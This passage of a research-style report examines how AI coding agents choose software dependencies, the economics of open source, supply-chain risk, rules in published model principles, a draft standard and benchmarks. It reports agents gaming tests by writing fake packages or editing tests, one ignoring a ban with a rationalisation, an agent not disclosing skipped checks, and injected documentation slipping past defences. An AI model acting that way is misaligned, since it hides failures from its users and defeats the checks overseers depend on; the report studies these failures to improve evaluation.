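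Models do far better in Python than in the two rarest languages. Among the larger languages, though, popularity matters much less for the best model, DeepSeek-V3, which did better in Rust than in C. A language may need a certain amount of public code before models can write it well, after which more code helps less. The paper's summary overstates DeepSeek-V3's average lead in the five popular languages over the other four, giving it as 44.8 points when the reported pass rates show a lead of 28.

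Some of the failures may also come from the test itself. Gemini 2.0 Flash solved none of the 3,011 Erlang problems, even the easy ones, and 2,918 of its programs didn't compile. A model that was weak at Erlang could do that badly, but so could one that formatted its answers in a way the judge rejected. DeepSeek-V3 solved 732 of the same problems, so the judge did accept correct Erlang.

In a second experiment, the researchers had Cursor, CodeBuddy and GitHub Copilot build 17 ordinary applications, such as a library catalogue, with each of six combinations of web frameworks. The models were Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5, both now more than a year old. The researchers wrote no code and only passed error messages back to the tools. Applications built with established combinations, such as React with Express, often worked within three attempts. Those built with SolidJS and Actix, a newer pair, often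 needed more than five attempts or never worked.

Popularity only partly explains these results, too. The tools also struggled with Svelte and FastAPI, although each has about as many GitHub stars as Django, which did well. The frameworks' age, or how rarely they are used together, may matter more than popularity. Each prompt specified the frameworks, so the results show how well the tools worked with them, not which ones they would have chosen. The paper acknowledges that it can't separate what AI adds from advantages that popular technologies already had. But if agents do work better with established frameworks, users have a practical reason to prefer those frameworks, which could keep the loop going even if the models have no bias.

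### Signs of variety

Agents don't always choose the established option. Claude's switch from Prisma to the newer Drizzle shows that a model update can change which library an agent usually chooses, and an agent that reads current documentation can use a library that wasn't in its model's training data. Older evidence, however, suggests that models favor established libraries. In *How Robust are LLM-Generated Library Imports?*, the third-party libraries that models recommended had a median age of more than seven years.

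Programmers who use AI also seem to try more libraries. Daniotti and colleagues found that developers took up 2.2% more new libraries when AI wrote about 30% of their code than when they used no AI. They compared each developer with the same person at other times, but AI may not have caused the increase, since people may turn to AI when they start an unfamiliar project. The finding is compatible with Batikas's, because each programmer can use a wider range of libraries while the group's choices become more alike. This happens, for example, if a thousand programmers each try pandas for the first time.

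Burtch's data suggest that choices with little effect on how a program works are the most likely to converge. The data cover 61,565 Python programs submitted to 285 machine-learning contests on the site Kaggle between 2019 and mid-2026. Many programs set a random seed, an arbitrary number that makes results repeatable, and 42 has long been a favourite because of a joke in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. Among programs that set a seed, the share using 42 rose from just over 40% when ChatGPT appeared to 91.9% in May 2026. The programs' wording also became more alike, but their overall approaches and the machine-learning algorithms they called did not.

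Burtch's explanation is that contestants specify the algorithm and leave the seed to the AI. Developers who use agents often let them choose the library too, so library choices may resemble seed choices more than algorithm choices. Contests also reward people for being different, unlike most ordinary software projects.

### More users and less income

Agents could harm open source even if their choices of libraries were perfectly varied. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (Koren, Békés and colleagues, 2026), a paper by economists, models what happens when people stop interacting with the projects whose code they use. Vibe coding means telling an AI what to build without reading the code it writes.

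In the model, a developer pays to write a package before knowing how good it will be, then publishes it if the expected reward covers the fixed cost of documenting and maintaining it. Users pick a published package and use it directly or through an agent. Agents make every package more useful and make new software cheaper to write. The crucial assumption is that maintainers earn only from direct users, who read the documentation, discover paid products and spread the maintainer's reputation. If a share v of users go through agents, the reward per user falls to 1 − v times its original level.

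The number of published packages then falls in the same proportion. The effect on users' welfare, U, relative to a world without vibe coding is

U/U₀ = (1 − v)^[(1/σ − 1/θ)(1 + β/(γ − β))]

σ describes how easily users can swap one package for another, and θ how easily they can swap direct use for use through an agent. β is the contribution of existing software to making new software, and a higher γ means that packages differ less in quality. The model assumes that θ is larger than σ, which makes the exponent positive, so welfare always falls as v rises.

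With the economists' preferred values (σ = 1.5, θ = 3, β = 1/3 and γ = 3), if 70% of use goes through agents, they make each package 49% more useful. But 70% of the packages disappear, which by itself cuts welfare to 45% of its former level, and the average quality of the rest falls by 5%. Multiplying 1.49 by 0.45 and 0.95 gives 0.64, so welfare falls by 36%.

For as many developers to write packages as before, the reward per user could fall by at most 11%. Users who go through agents would therefore have to bring in at least 84% as much reward as direct users. But if only professional developers use agents and everyone else still visits the projects, about 16% more developers write packages, with the same values.

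The loss depends heavily on σ, which the economists took from a study of video games because nobody had estimated it for open-source packages. If σ were 2.5, the loss would be 9% instead of 36%. They think packages are harder to swap than games, which would make the loss larger. That seems right for databases but doubtful for the many small packages that do nearly the same job.

The model also keeps maintenance costs fixed. If agents cut those by 70% as well, the number of published packages wouldn't fall. And many maintainers don't depend on attention from users. The economists themselves cite a survey that puts organisations' contributions to open source at $7.7 billion a year, mostly in employees' time. In a blog post, *Will "Vibe Coding" Kill Open Source?*, a developer also questions whether so many projects rely on contact with their users.

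Tailwind, a toolkit for styling web pages, is the clearest real example. In a January comment quoted by Willison (2026), its creator, Adam Wathan, said that visits to the documentation had fallen by about 40% since early 2023 and revenue by nearly 80%, even though more people than ever used the toolkit. Customers discovered the company's paid products only through the documentation. The Decoder's *Tailwind's shattered business model is a grim warning for every business* reports that the company laid off 75% of its engineers, leaving three owners, one engineer and a part-time employee. Revenue fell about twice as much as visits, so lost visits probably don't explain the whole decline. Agents may also build the kind of page components that Tailwind sells.

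Broader evidence is thinner. *Who cleans up after the vibe coding party* describes an experiment by Koren's team with six coding models. Packages the models often recommended gained many downloads, but not the engagement that usually sustains maintainers. The models may have recommended these packages because they were already growing, and automated installations inflate download counts. The team also cites a finding that ChatGPT reduced activity on Stack Overflow by about 25% within six months, though that measures public discussion, not income.

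Open-source activity appears to have grown with the use of AI tools. *The Impact of Generative AI on Collaborative Open-Source Software Development* used GitHub's own data and found that Copilot raised code contributions to projects by 5.9%. *From Conversation to Contribution* (2026) found that, across 1,356 repositories, projects generally gained contributors after adopting AI tools, though these were mostly small, young projects. Socket's *AI has taken over open source* (2026) estimates that AI has more than doubled the number of new npm packages each month. This estimate is rough because Socket, which sells security tools, inferred AI use from the number of dashes in package descriptions.

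*The impact of generative AI on open-source projects* (Li, 2026) found that AI increased the number of new projects but not the output of existing ones, which may have fallen. The effect on existing projects is more worrying because agents mostly depend on existing packages.

### One compromised default, many victims

If most agents choose the same library, one malicious release can harm all their users at once. Suppose 1,000 projects need a library, and any library has a 1% chance each year of a malicious release that harms every project using it. If all the projects use the same library, there is a 1% chance each year that all 1,000 are harmed at once. If they divide evenly among ten libraries, there is about a 10% chance of at least one attack, but each attack harms only 100 projects, so the average is ten harmed projects a year in both cases.

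In this example, variety only makes the worst case smaller. That helps if simultaneous failures do more harm than separate ones, as when a hospital and its suppliers lose their systems on the same day. Variety also lowers the average number of victims if attackers prefer popular targets. If a library with a tenth of the users had a tenth of the risk, the average would fall from ten to one.

Popular packages have more people watching them. Malicious releases of well-known packages usually disappear within hours, while obscure malicious packages can stay up for years. Spreading choices across ten libraries also offers no protection if they all require the same transitive dependency and an attacker takes it over.

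Using agents from several companies may not help much either. *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* reports that six models specified numpy 2.2.5, although their stated training data ended before that version came out. It concludes that they guessed a plausible next version number, though some may have been trained on newer data than their developers stated. Either way, an attacker who compromised a version that many models write from memory could reach users of all those models.

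Staggered updates are a more dependable defence than variety. *VibeGuard* (2026) uses the malicious Axios releases to show the danger of loose version rules, which allow new releases to be installed immediately. If projects keep lock files and wait different lengths of time before updating, they can all use Axios without all installing its newest release on the same day.

### What an agent owes the ecosystem

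The simplest policy is for an agent to respect licences and otherwise serve only its user, who set the task and will live with the result. An agent that quietly gave up some of the user's interests for the good of open source would be as hard to trust as one that favoured a sponsor. Serving the user also helps the ecosystem to some extent, because users benefit from well-maintained libraries. However, the loop and the lost income result from choices that each suit the individual user, so no single user has a reason to change anything. That is a good argument for someone to act, but it doesn't justify giving one user a worse result because of a problem that millions share.

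An agent could instead vary its choices when two libraries are equally good. The user loses nothing, and the effect in the formula is large. If every agent broke ties by picking the more popular library, a library with a 60% share would reach 100% in one round, whereas random picks would bring it to 50%. But real ties are uncommon, so this may not slow the loop much.

The agent should choose at random only after it has compared the libraries directly and found no difference except how well known they are. If the harness saves the result for the company's later projects, this takes little work and gives newer libraries some chance of being chosen.

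The case for reporting bugs is stronger. An agent that finds a flaw and works around it leaves every other user to run into it, and its own user has to maintain the workaround. But maintainers already receive more machine-written reports and code than they can check. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (2026) explains that AI has made contributions easy to produce but harder to evaluate. *Vibe Coding* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues, 2026) reports that Daniel Stenberg, who created the download tool curl, ended its six-year-old programme of paying for bug reports because of such submissions. The Rust project has banned "vibecoded" contributions. Geerling, who manages over 300 projects, notes in *AI is destroying Open Source, and it's not even good yet* that GitHub now lets maintainers turn off pull requests entirely.

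A duty to report every suspected bug would therefore hurt the people it is meant to help. Stenberg also praises skilled people who use AI to find deep flaws that earlier tools missed, so the quality of a report matters more than whether AI helped write it. An agent should reproduce the bug on the current release, look for an existing report and read the project's rules on AI. It can then draft a short report for the user to check and send. The user has to approve the report because the example that triggers the bug may contain private code.

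Paying maintainers is harder for an agent, which has no money of its own. But it can tell a user which maintainers ask for funding, since npm packages can include a funding link. Koren and colleagues propose that AI companies share subscription income with maintainers according to how often agents use each package, much as Spotify pays musicians. The companies could record that use cheaply, and maintainers would earn something from people who never visit their sites.

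Payment by use would also invite fraud, as the tea reward scheme did on npm. Most of the money would go to packages that agents already favour, and maintainers would have a new reason to write descriptions that attract agents. Grants for widely used but poorly funded packages would avoid much of this, though someone would have to choose the recipients. Either way, the companies that sell agents and the businesses that rely on the code should pay, because an agent in the middle of a task can't decide to spend their money.

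## Writing the standard down and deciding when the agent must ask

An agent will reliably check package names and respect waiting periods only if somebody has put those rules where the model or the harness will apply them. A rule can go in a model developer's published general principles, the harness's instructions, a project file, an organisation's policy, or a hook. These places differ in who can change the rule and how easily the model can ignore it.

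### General principles for the model

OpenAI publishes its principles as the Model Spec, and Anthropic publishes a constitution for Claude. Both companies use these documents in training.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks instructions by where they come from. Root rules come only from the Spec, and nobody can override them. Below them are OpenAI's system-level rules, then instructions from the developer who built the application, then the user's. The Spec also contains user-level defaults, which apply until someone explicitly overrides them, and guidelines, which context alone can override. Tool output and quoted text have no authority unless a higher-ranking instruction grants it.

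OpenAI revised the Spec on 29 October 2026. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the two versions and finds the ranking essentially unchanged. But OpenAI moved the principle on controlling and communicating side effects from root level to user level, so a user can probably waive it by writing "install whatever you need and don't report it". Context can't override a user-level default, so the principle still applies in a project that already has 200 dependencies. Mowshowitz regrets the change but reports Claude Opus's view that it makes no practical difference.

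Anthropic's January 2026 constitution relies more on judgement. Anthropic argues, in a passage quoted by The Decoder, that models have to apply broad principles in new situations "rather than mechanically following specific rules", though it keeps rigid rules for a few absolute prohibitions. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* also calls for good judgement where instructions don't cover a situation. Even so, Mowshowitz sees the Spec as mainly a set of rules and the constitution as mainly a description of character.

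Most of this guidance is general, so applying it to libraries takes some inference. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) and Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) are news reports on further parts of the revised Spec. OpenAI explained its commitment on commercial motives in a March 2026 post. Mowshowitz's *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* quotes Anthropic's text on declining a task. The first five positions below are OpenAI's, and the last is Anthropic's.

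| Subject | Published position | Source | Inference for third-party code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Don't get round a prohibition by delegation or indirect action | Mowshowitz | If the user bans new dependencies, the agent can't have a script or another agent install one |
| Side effects | Account for the foreseeable consequences of an action | Newsroom America | The agent answers for install scripts and transitive dependencies too |
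| Impartiality | Serve the user's benefit, not revenue | OpenAI | Codex shouldn't favour uv because OpenAI has agreed to buy its maker |
| Professional standards | Follow relevant professional norms and do work people can rely on | Newsroom America | Check names, licences and upkeep as a careful engineer would |
| Asking | State the assumption or ask if something is unclear, sensitive or costly | KIberblick | Ask before signing up for a paid service |
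| Declining | Help fully, or make clear where the help falls short | Mowshowitz | Tell the user about any package the agent left out because it distrusted it |

The inference about impartiality is the weakest, because a commitment about the company's motives might not cover a preference that training created by accident.

The revised Spec also has a root-level rule that a model should treat side effects as real unless told otherwise, even if the task looks like a test. This should rule out installing a doubtful package on the assumption that the project is only an exercise.

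General principles apply to every user, including those who have never thought about dependencies. But they can't specify which registries a project has approved, and models don't always follow them. OpenAI acknowledges that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", and Anthropic gives a similar warning about Claude. Users can therefore hold a company to its published principles, but they still need other safeguards.

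### Harness instructions and project files

The harness's instructions can be more specific, because their author knows that the model is writing code, but their wording still affects whether the model can comply. The OpenSSF's August 2025 guide to instructions for AI code assistants includes the advice to "prefer the latest stable release". Sharma and colleagues quote this as a rule that a prompt can't enforce. A model that remembers version 4 as the latest can try to follow the advice and still write an old version. The advice also conflicts with a waiting period, since the latest release may be an hour old.

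If an instruction names a command to run, the agent doesn't have to rely on its memory. In Sharma and colleagues' experiment, the stale Rust versions came from agents that typed a version number instead of running `cargo add`, which looks it up. The researchers suggest that a system prompt requiring `cargo add` could prevent this, though a model may ignore that instruction too.

A project rule file such as `AGENTS.md` can record decisions that nobody outside the team would know. It might tell the agent to use Polars for large files, or to ask before adding any package that will run in production. The file's authority depends on how it reaches the model. Under the Model Spec's ranking, a rule file that the harness copies into the user's message should carry the user's authority. If the agent opens the file with a tool, the text has no authority unless somebody has told the agent to follow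 it.

The same reasoning applies to a README, but a user's request can authorize part of it. Asking an agent to install a project's dependencies, as in Bagmar and Saraf's tests, plausibly lets the agent follow the README on which packages to install, but not on which registry to trust. If the agent treats the whole file as the user's words, whoever last edited it can choose where the code comes from.

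Ranking instructions by authority doesn't fully protect an agent from harmful documentation, because the agent may not treat an example it copies from a manual as an instruction. Bagmar and Saraf cite experiments by Qu and colleagues in which strong defences stopped every attack written as an explicit instruction. When the same payload was in documentation that the agent reused, it got through in 11.6% to 33.5% of cases.

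Rule files are also easy to change. Bagmar and Saraf warn that projects often merge documentation-only changes automatically. Anyone who can get a line merged into the README may be able to do the same with `AGENTS.md`, so projects shouldn't keep a list of approved registries only there.

### Organisation policy and permission prompts

An organisation's policy is the natural place for rules that one project shouldn't decide alone, such as which licences are acceptable and how much an agent may spend. But a policy document on the company's intranet has no effect until somebody turns it into harness settings or hooks. A company can also point every installer at its own registry, which serves only approved packages. That works whichever agent a developer uses, but it doesn't catch code copied from a website.

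Many organisations rely on permission prompts instead. When Bagmar and Saraf tested four harnesses in mid-2026, Claude Code normally showed each command and waited for the user's approval. Copilot CLI, Codex CLI and Cursor's command-line agent ran commands immediately if the user had started them with an automatic-execution option. None of the four had a built-in check that a package existed, came from a trusted registry or was free of known flaws.

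A prompt for approval should give the user enough information to judge the request. If it shows only `pip install -r requirements.txt`, the user can't see that the file lists 40 packages and adds an extra registry on its last line. A better prompt would list the packages that are new to the project, their registries and any failed checks.

Written rules and automatic checks can also work together outside programming. OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, combine rules the user sets with a separate check before the agent acts (*How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots*, 2026).

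### What a program can check and what it can't

Bagmar and Saraf define a secure installation by three properties: the package comes from a trusted registry, its name matches what the developer needs, and the requested version has no known unpatched flaw. A hook can look up the registry and the version, but it can only partly test whether the name matches the need.

A hook that checks whether a package exists and is old enough will let an agent install the PyPI package `sklearn` by mistake. `sklearn` is a deprecated placeholder whose description directs users to scikit-learn, the machine-learning library they almost certainly wanted, so an agent that reads the description will see the mistake at once. The placeholder still had about 1.77 million downloads in the 30 days before Bagmar and Saraf checked in June 2026.

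Hooks can also reject unusual choices that a project has good reason to make. For example, Sharma and colleagues' version hook rejects the constraint `pandas<3`. If the project's code doesn't run on pandas 3, the agent can satisfy the hook only by breaking the project. An exception that records the package, the reason and a review date solves this. The agent can propose the exception, but a person should approve it, because an agent that can approve its own exceptions can bypass the hook.

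Hooks are also limited to the actions their authors thought of. An agent that can't run `pip install` might download the archive and copy the files into the project. OpenAI's principle against indirectly getting around a prohibition rules this out, but it only helps if the model follows it.

Need, fit and maintenance require judgement. A program can count the packages in a manifest, but it can't determine whether the next one saves enough work to justify adding it. It can detect that a package has had no release for two years, but the package may be neglected or may be a tiny function that is finished. A fixed two-year limit would reject the finished function and accept an abandoned library whose publishing script still produces a release every month.

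A rule that depends on the model's attention will fail some of the time, because a model may not use its judgement. One of Bagmar and Saraf's agents installed `tdqm`, a misspelling of the progress-bar library tqdm, and did not list the checks it had skipped until they asked.

Anthropic argues that rigid rules can backfire in situations they don't fit. Its example, as The Decoder reports, is "Always recommend professional help when discussing emotional topics". "Always use the latest version" can backfire in the same way. "Install only from approved registries" seldom does, because a program can establish the facts and legitimate exceptions can be added to the list. A rule should therefore be a fixed check if the answer is on record and breaking the rule could do serious damage. Otherwise it should be a default that the model applies and explains.

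### When to act, ask or refuse

Agents in tests rarely stop to ask. Sharma and colleagues report that agents ended only one of 720 runs with a clarifying question. In Amplifying's first survey, where the requests left bigger decisions open, Claude Code asked a question or requested permission in about 8% of responses.

Asking more questions wouldn't necessarily be better. At two minutes per approval, Bloom Security's upper figure of about 350 installations a month would take a developer nearly 12 hours. Most people would soon approve every request without reading it, including the important one.

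A rough way to decide is to ask when

q × R > A

Here q is the probability that the user would object to the choice, R is the time it would take to undo by the time they notice, and A is the time they lose if the agent interrupts them to ask. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a developer would object to a small test library, which would take 20 minutes to remove. Asking saves one minute on average and takes two, so the agent should go ahead. If there is a 50% chance that the developer would object to a new database, and switching back would take two working days, asking saves a day on average. These numbers are invented, but the difference between the cases is so large that an agent doesn't need good estimates.

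R has to include damage that can't be undone, such as a package stealing a key or an agent sending customers' addresses to an outside company. The formula also assumes that the user reads the question. If users read only one question in ten, each question is worth a tenth as much, which is another reason to ask fewer of them.

An agent also needs to distinguish uncertainty about the facts from uncertainty about what the user wants. The user probably doesn't know whether `tabula` or `tabula-py` extracts tables from PDFs, so the agent should look it up. But it should ask whether the company would pay $30 a month to avoid running its own mail server, because it has no way to look that up.

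In an example from OpenAI's 2025 Spec, a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files. An agent told to "clean up the dependencies" could make the same mistake by removing a package that only the release script uses. It should find out what uses the package before deciding whether it needs to ask the user anything.

These considerations give an order for the decision:

1. Refuse if a fixed rule forbids the action or there is good evidence that the code is malicious. Tell the user why the work stopped and suggest another way to do the task.
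2. Look up anything that has a public answer, such as the package's name, price or licence.
3. Ask if the action would spend money, give anyone new access to data or systems, replace something the user chose, or be expensive to undo. Skip the question if the user has already approved that specific action.
4. Otherwise, act and record the choice.

An agent should interpret earlier approval narrowly. KIberblick reports that OpenAI doesn't want a model to treat a request made in one context as a lasting preference. A developer who agreed to one paid service for a demonstration hasn't agreed to the next. KIberblick also describes a Spec example in which an agent pays bills automatically but asks before paying one with changed bank details. By analogy, an agent with standing permission to install updates should ask if an update comes from a different registry than before.

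The user's power to approve has limits too. A developer who has been warned about a flaw can accept it on a personal project, but can't waive an employer's policy or agree on customers' behalf to code that steals their data.

Often nobody is there to answer, because the agent is running overnight or in an automated build. It should then finish whatever doesn't depend on the answer, leave the current setup in place and put the question at the top of its report. If it took silence as permission, it would be least careful in unattended runs, where mistakes take longest to notice.

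### Four decisions

**A small test library.** The tests for a date program fail after midnight because they depend on today's date. The library freezegun lets a test set the clock. If the package passes the checks and no rule bans new dependencies, the agent can add it to the test dependencies without asking, because removing it later would affect only the tests. The agent should still apply the same security checks, since a test library usually runs with the same access as any other package.

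**A paid service.** A shop wants its program to email receipts, and an outside delivery service would do this better than the shop's own server. The agent should ask before it creates an account or accepts any terms, even if the service has a free tier, because customers' addresses will go to another company. Before asking, it can compare prices and write the code so that the service's key comes from a setting. The question should give the expected monthly cost and one alternative. If the shop already has a contract with a suitable service, the agent should use that one and ask only if the new use would raise the bill noticeably.

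Suppose a machine-learning project's requirements file adds an unfamiliar package registry at a PyTorch address. PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, has its own registry for versions built for particular graphics cards. Bagmar and Saraf found that one such address appears in more than 10,000 requirements files on GitHub, though their count is rough and includes copies of the same projects. The agent can confirm in PyTorch's documentation that the address is genuine.

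Combining the two registries still isn't safe. In an earlier attack, someone uploaded a package to PyPI with the same name as torchtriton, an internal PyTorch dependency. People who ran the standard install command got the attacker's version, which stole their login keys. The agent should propose a configuration that takes only the named PyTorch packages from the extra registry, which uv supports, and ask the developer to approve it once. If no project's official documentation mentions the registry's address, the agent shouldn't install anything from it until someone who knows the registry has vouched for it. Even then, the agent should refuse to install the package if it turns out to contain code that collects passwords.

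Suppose a user asks for PostgreSQL, but the agent's sandbox has no PostgreSQL server, so the tests fail. Switching to SQLite, which needs no server, would make them pass. The agent still has to keep PostgreSQL, even if it thinks, perhaps correctly, that SQLite is enough for such a small program. According to KIberblick, under the revised Spec, an inferred preference never overrides an explicit instruction. Mowshowitz quotes a related passage, in which OpenAI tells the model not to treat its prediction of what a user will eventually decide as a decision already made.

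The agent can mention that SQLite would be simpler and ask whether the user wants to change. Meanwhile, it should try to start a temporary PostgreSQL server. If it can't, it should deliver the code and say that the database tests didn't run. Using SQLite only for the tests is a smaller change, but the agent should still disclose it, because the two databases treat some data types and queries differently, so code that passes on SQLite may still fail on PostgreSQL.

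### A draft standard

In this draft, a fixed rule is one that nobody can waive in an ordinary task request. To change one, whoever is responsible for the policy has to edit the harness's settings. A user can override a default with an explicit instruction.

| | Rule | Status | Who applies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Obey limits on new dependencies, including when using scripts, copied code or other agents. | Fixed | Hook and model |
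| 2 | Use existing project code or the standard library if it does the job. Otherwise compare candidates against written requirements. | Default | Model |
| 3 | Before installing, confirm the exact package name and use only approved registries. | Fixed | Model for the name, hook for the registry |
| 4 | Never install a release with reported malware. Report a known vulnerability before installing and get approval to continue. | Fixed | Hook |
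| 5 | Use only code whose licence the organisation allows. | Fixed | Hook for packages, model for snippets |
| 6 | Require stronger evidence of trust for code with more access. | Default | Model |
| 7 | Choose the newest compatible release that has passed the waiting period. | Default | Hook, with recorded exceptions |
| 8 | Keep any library, service or database the user chose unless the user agrees to replace it. | Fixed | Model |
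| 9 | Get specific approval before spending money, opening an account or sharing data with another company. | Fixed | Hook where possible, otherwise model |
| 10 | Record each new dependency, and disclose commercial ties and any part of the task left undone. | Fixed | Hook and model |

Some of these classifications are debatable. Rule 4 does not ban vulnerable versions outright, although a ban would be simpler to enforce. Sometimes every compatible version has a known flaw, and the flaw may be in code that the project never runs. A ban would then push developers to disable the hook, which would also remove its protection against malware. The waiting period is a default because an urgent security fix can justify an exception.

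Rule 8 depends on the model because a hook usually can't detect what the user chose. If a team lists its settled choices in the project's rule file, a simple program can flag any change that removes one.

For a script that someone will use once and delete, the user can reasonably switch off the defaults if it runs in a sandbox without keys or a network connection. Most of the fixed rules add little work there, because the hook does its lookups in seconds and a throwaway script rarely involves a paid service.

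The record in rule 10 needs only three lines, and it belongs in the commit message or pull request, where a reviewer will see it. For python-dateutil, it might read:

```
Added: python-dateutil 2.9.0.post0 from PyPI; also installs six
Reason: log files mix several date formats, so one strptime pattern won't do
Checks: name, registry, licence and advisories passed; approval not required
```

The hook should fill in the results on the third line, since a model could write "passed" without running anything. If somebody approved a cost or an exception, the same line should give that person's name and the limit they set. The second line should give the reason for choosing the package and any commercial tie between the package and the agent's developer. If the log files switch to a single format after the review, a maintainer can see from that line that the project no longer needs python-dateutil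 and remove it.

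## Measuring and training good selection

A company that writes a standard like this must still check whether its agents meet it. Public benchmarks for coding agents usually report the share of tasks in which the agent's code passes a set of tests. According to *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* (2026), code that passes a benchmark's tests can fail the broader tests that developers wrote. Benchmark tests also rarely examine dependencies, so an agent can pass every test even if it installs a second date library in a project that already has one.

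### What a passing test leaves out

*Code That Works, Environments That Don't* (Vangala and Malik, 2026) measures what tests miss. Vangala and Malik gave Claude Code, Codex and Gemini Code Assist 50 small tasks, such as analysing a CSV file, in each of four languages. When a program failed to run, they sent the error back to the agent, up to ten times. In every language, each agent eventually produced working programs for at least 94% of the tasks, so a benchmark of final success would have rated all three nearly perfect.

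The researchers also marked in advance the tasks that the language's standard library could handle alone. Claude Code added at least one outside package in 91.8% of these, averaged across the languages. The prompt asked for a manifest of all dependencies, which may have encouraged the agents to add some. But Codex received the same prompt and added far fewer in Python and JavaScript, so the prompt can't fully explain Claude Code's rate.

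A check for unused packages would have missed most of the packages Claude Code added to Python programs. Vangala and Malik traced which packages each program loaded as it ran, and the Python programs loaded an average of 99% of the packages Claude Code had declared. Claude Code had written the programs to use these packages, even where the standard library would have been enough.

An agent can also pass tests by faking a package. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (Matter, 2026), a student project at Uppsala University, describes an experiment in which agents had to set up repositories that needed a package they couldn't legitimately obtain, for example because it was on a company server they couldn't reach. The tests could pass only if the agent wrote a fake replacement or changed the tests. Matter built a simple agent and ran it with Qwen3.5-Plus and GPT-5.6 Luna.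 With no special instructions, each model cheated in all 16 runs.

In another harness, the prompt banned replacements. One agent mentioned the ban but wrote a replacement anyway, saying, "This is the expected environment setup, not a test workaround."

### DepDec-Bench

In January 2026, Singla and colleagues proposed DepDec-Bench, a benchmark to score dependency decisions directly. Each task supplies a fixed copy of a project, its tests and a reference date. The tasks fall into four families. The examples in the first two rows come from the proposal, and those in the last two are illustrations.

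| Task family | What the agent should do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reuse available | Use a suitable package that the project already has | Fix date parsing with the installed python-dateutil |
| Justified addition | Add a permitted package, because the project lacks the function | Verify a signed message with an approved cryptography library |
| Avoid unnecessary addition | Use the standard library or existing code | Pad a number with zeros |
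| Safe version selection | Choose a permitted version with no known flaw | Update a library whose newest release is on a banned list |

The harness runs the tests and reports five other measures:

- whether the agent reused a suitable package, with credit only if the package appears in a record of what the program loaded or called
- a penalty for packages that the task didn't need
- whether new and updated packages obey lists of allowed and banned ones
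- whether the chosen versions had flaws that were public on the reference date
- how big an upgrade would repair a bad version choice, from a small patch to a new major version.

Every task comes in two tracks. The prompt states the dependency policy in one track, while in the other the benchmark applies its own unstated rules. An agent that does well only with a stated policy can follow instructions but doesn't make sound choices unprompted. The track without a stated policy is fair when the hidden rule is one that any careful engineer would follow, such as not writing your own cryptography. It is less fair when an agent loses points for picking a sound library that isn't on the benchmark's list.

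No finished version of DepDec-Bench seems to have appeared by early December 2026. Newer benchmarks each cover part of the decision. Sharma and colleagues score 60 tasks on whether a version is the latest. LibraryUseBench, from *Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?* (2026), tests how well an agent uses a library it has been told to use. In 24% of attempts with a minimal prompt, agents never opened the library. Vangala and Malik's tasks can reveal unneeded packages, but the study doesn't score licences, maintainers or known flaws.

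### Testing choices that have no single right answer

Singla and colleagues explain that a benchmark for dependency choices is hard to build because projects keep the final patch but seldom record the alternatives considered, and because there is rarely only one correct choice. A benchmark can still test whether an agent responds to the facts that should affect its choice.

A benchmark can use pairs of projects that differ in a single fact, as Singla and colleagues also plan to do. Two copies of a date program might be identical except that one runs on Python 3.9 and the other on 3.12, whose built-in parser accepts more formats. Or a sales report program might process a 50-megabyte file in one copy and a 30-gigabyte file in the other. The benchmark should give credit only if the agent chooses well in both projects. If only one project in each pair needs a new package, an agent that always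 adds one scores 50% when projects are graded separately, but 0% when they are graded as pairs.

Evaluators can shuffle the order of the tools in the same way. The tools should differ in some relevant way, such as whether they can CC a second person, so that an agent whose choice changes with the order is making a real mistake.

A benchmark should score security against a dated snapshot of the advisories, so that an agent doesn't lose points for flaws made public after that date. It should also freeze the registry at the same date and tell the agent the date. Otherwise, an agent built on a newer model might choose a real release that came out later, and the benchmark would wrongly count the version as invented.

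The people running the test also have to define what counts as an "unneeded" package in advance, since it is tempting to decide this after seeing the results. In the November recheck of invented package names, Churilov recorded a plan before contacting the registries and logged 20 later deviations from it, with dates and reasons.

For choices such as a database or web framework, experts can rate whether the agent's pick is acceptable without knowing which agent made it. The results should include how well the raters agree beyond what chance would produce. Cohen's kappa measures this for two raters:

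κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases in which the raters agree, and pₑ is the share in which they would agree by chance. Suppose two engineers each rate 100 choices, call 80 of them acceptable, and give the same answer in 80 cases. Two people who each approved 80% at random would still agree 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time, so κ is (0.80 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or about 0.38. Of the 30 choices that at least one engineer rejected, both rejected only 10. Scores based on these ratings would be of little use for detecting small differences between agents.

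A benchmark also needs harmless cases, because an agent that refuses everything unusual would do well on the attacks. Matter included a repository that looked incomplete but that agents could set up with a documented script. Agents set it up in every graded run, even under the strictest rules, and none wrongly reported a problem. This is encouraging, but it was only one repository. Harder harmless cases would include a genuine extra registry, a package whose import name differs from its install name, and a young package with one maintainer.

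Young packages are difficult for automatic checks too. *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui, 2026) describes a detector that checks whether a package exists and also considers its age, author and number of releases. On a set of requests for obscure libraries, these details produced ten extra warnings, all about two real packages. The detector estimated the chance of a problem at about 30%, and nobody has shown that either package is malicious. A benchmark should accept closer inspection of such a package but count calling it malware as an error.

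Each task also needs several runs. Vangala and Malik ran Claude Code three times on every task and never got the same list of declared packages all three times. In Python, the three runs together declared 5.5 packages per task on average, of which only 0.2 appeared in all three runs. Amplifying found much more consistent choices, but it compared only the main tool in each response.

### A scorecard for two agents

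The two agents below are invented. Each did the same 100 tasks, 25 from each DepDec-Bench family.

| Result | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Tests passed | 92 of 100 | 85 of 100 |
| Reused an existing package | 11 of 25 | 22 of 25 |
| Added a suitable package when the task needed one | 24 of 25 | 19 of 25 |
| Avoided an unneeded package | 9 of 25 | 22 of 25 |
| Chose a safe, permitted version | 17 of 25 | 23 of 25 |
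| Good choices in total | 61 of 100 | 86 of 100 |

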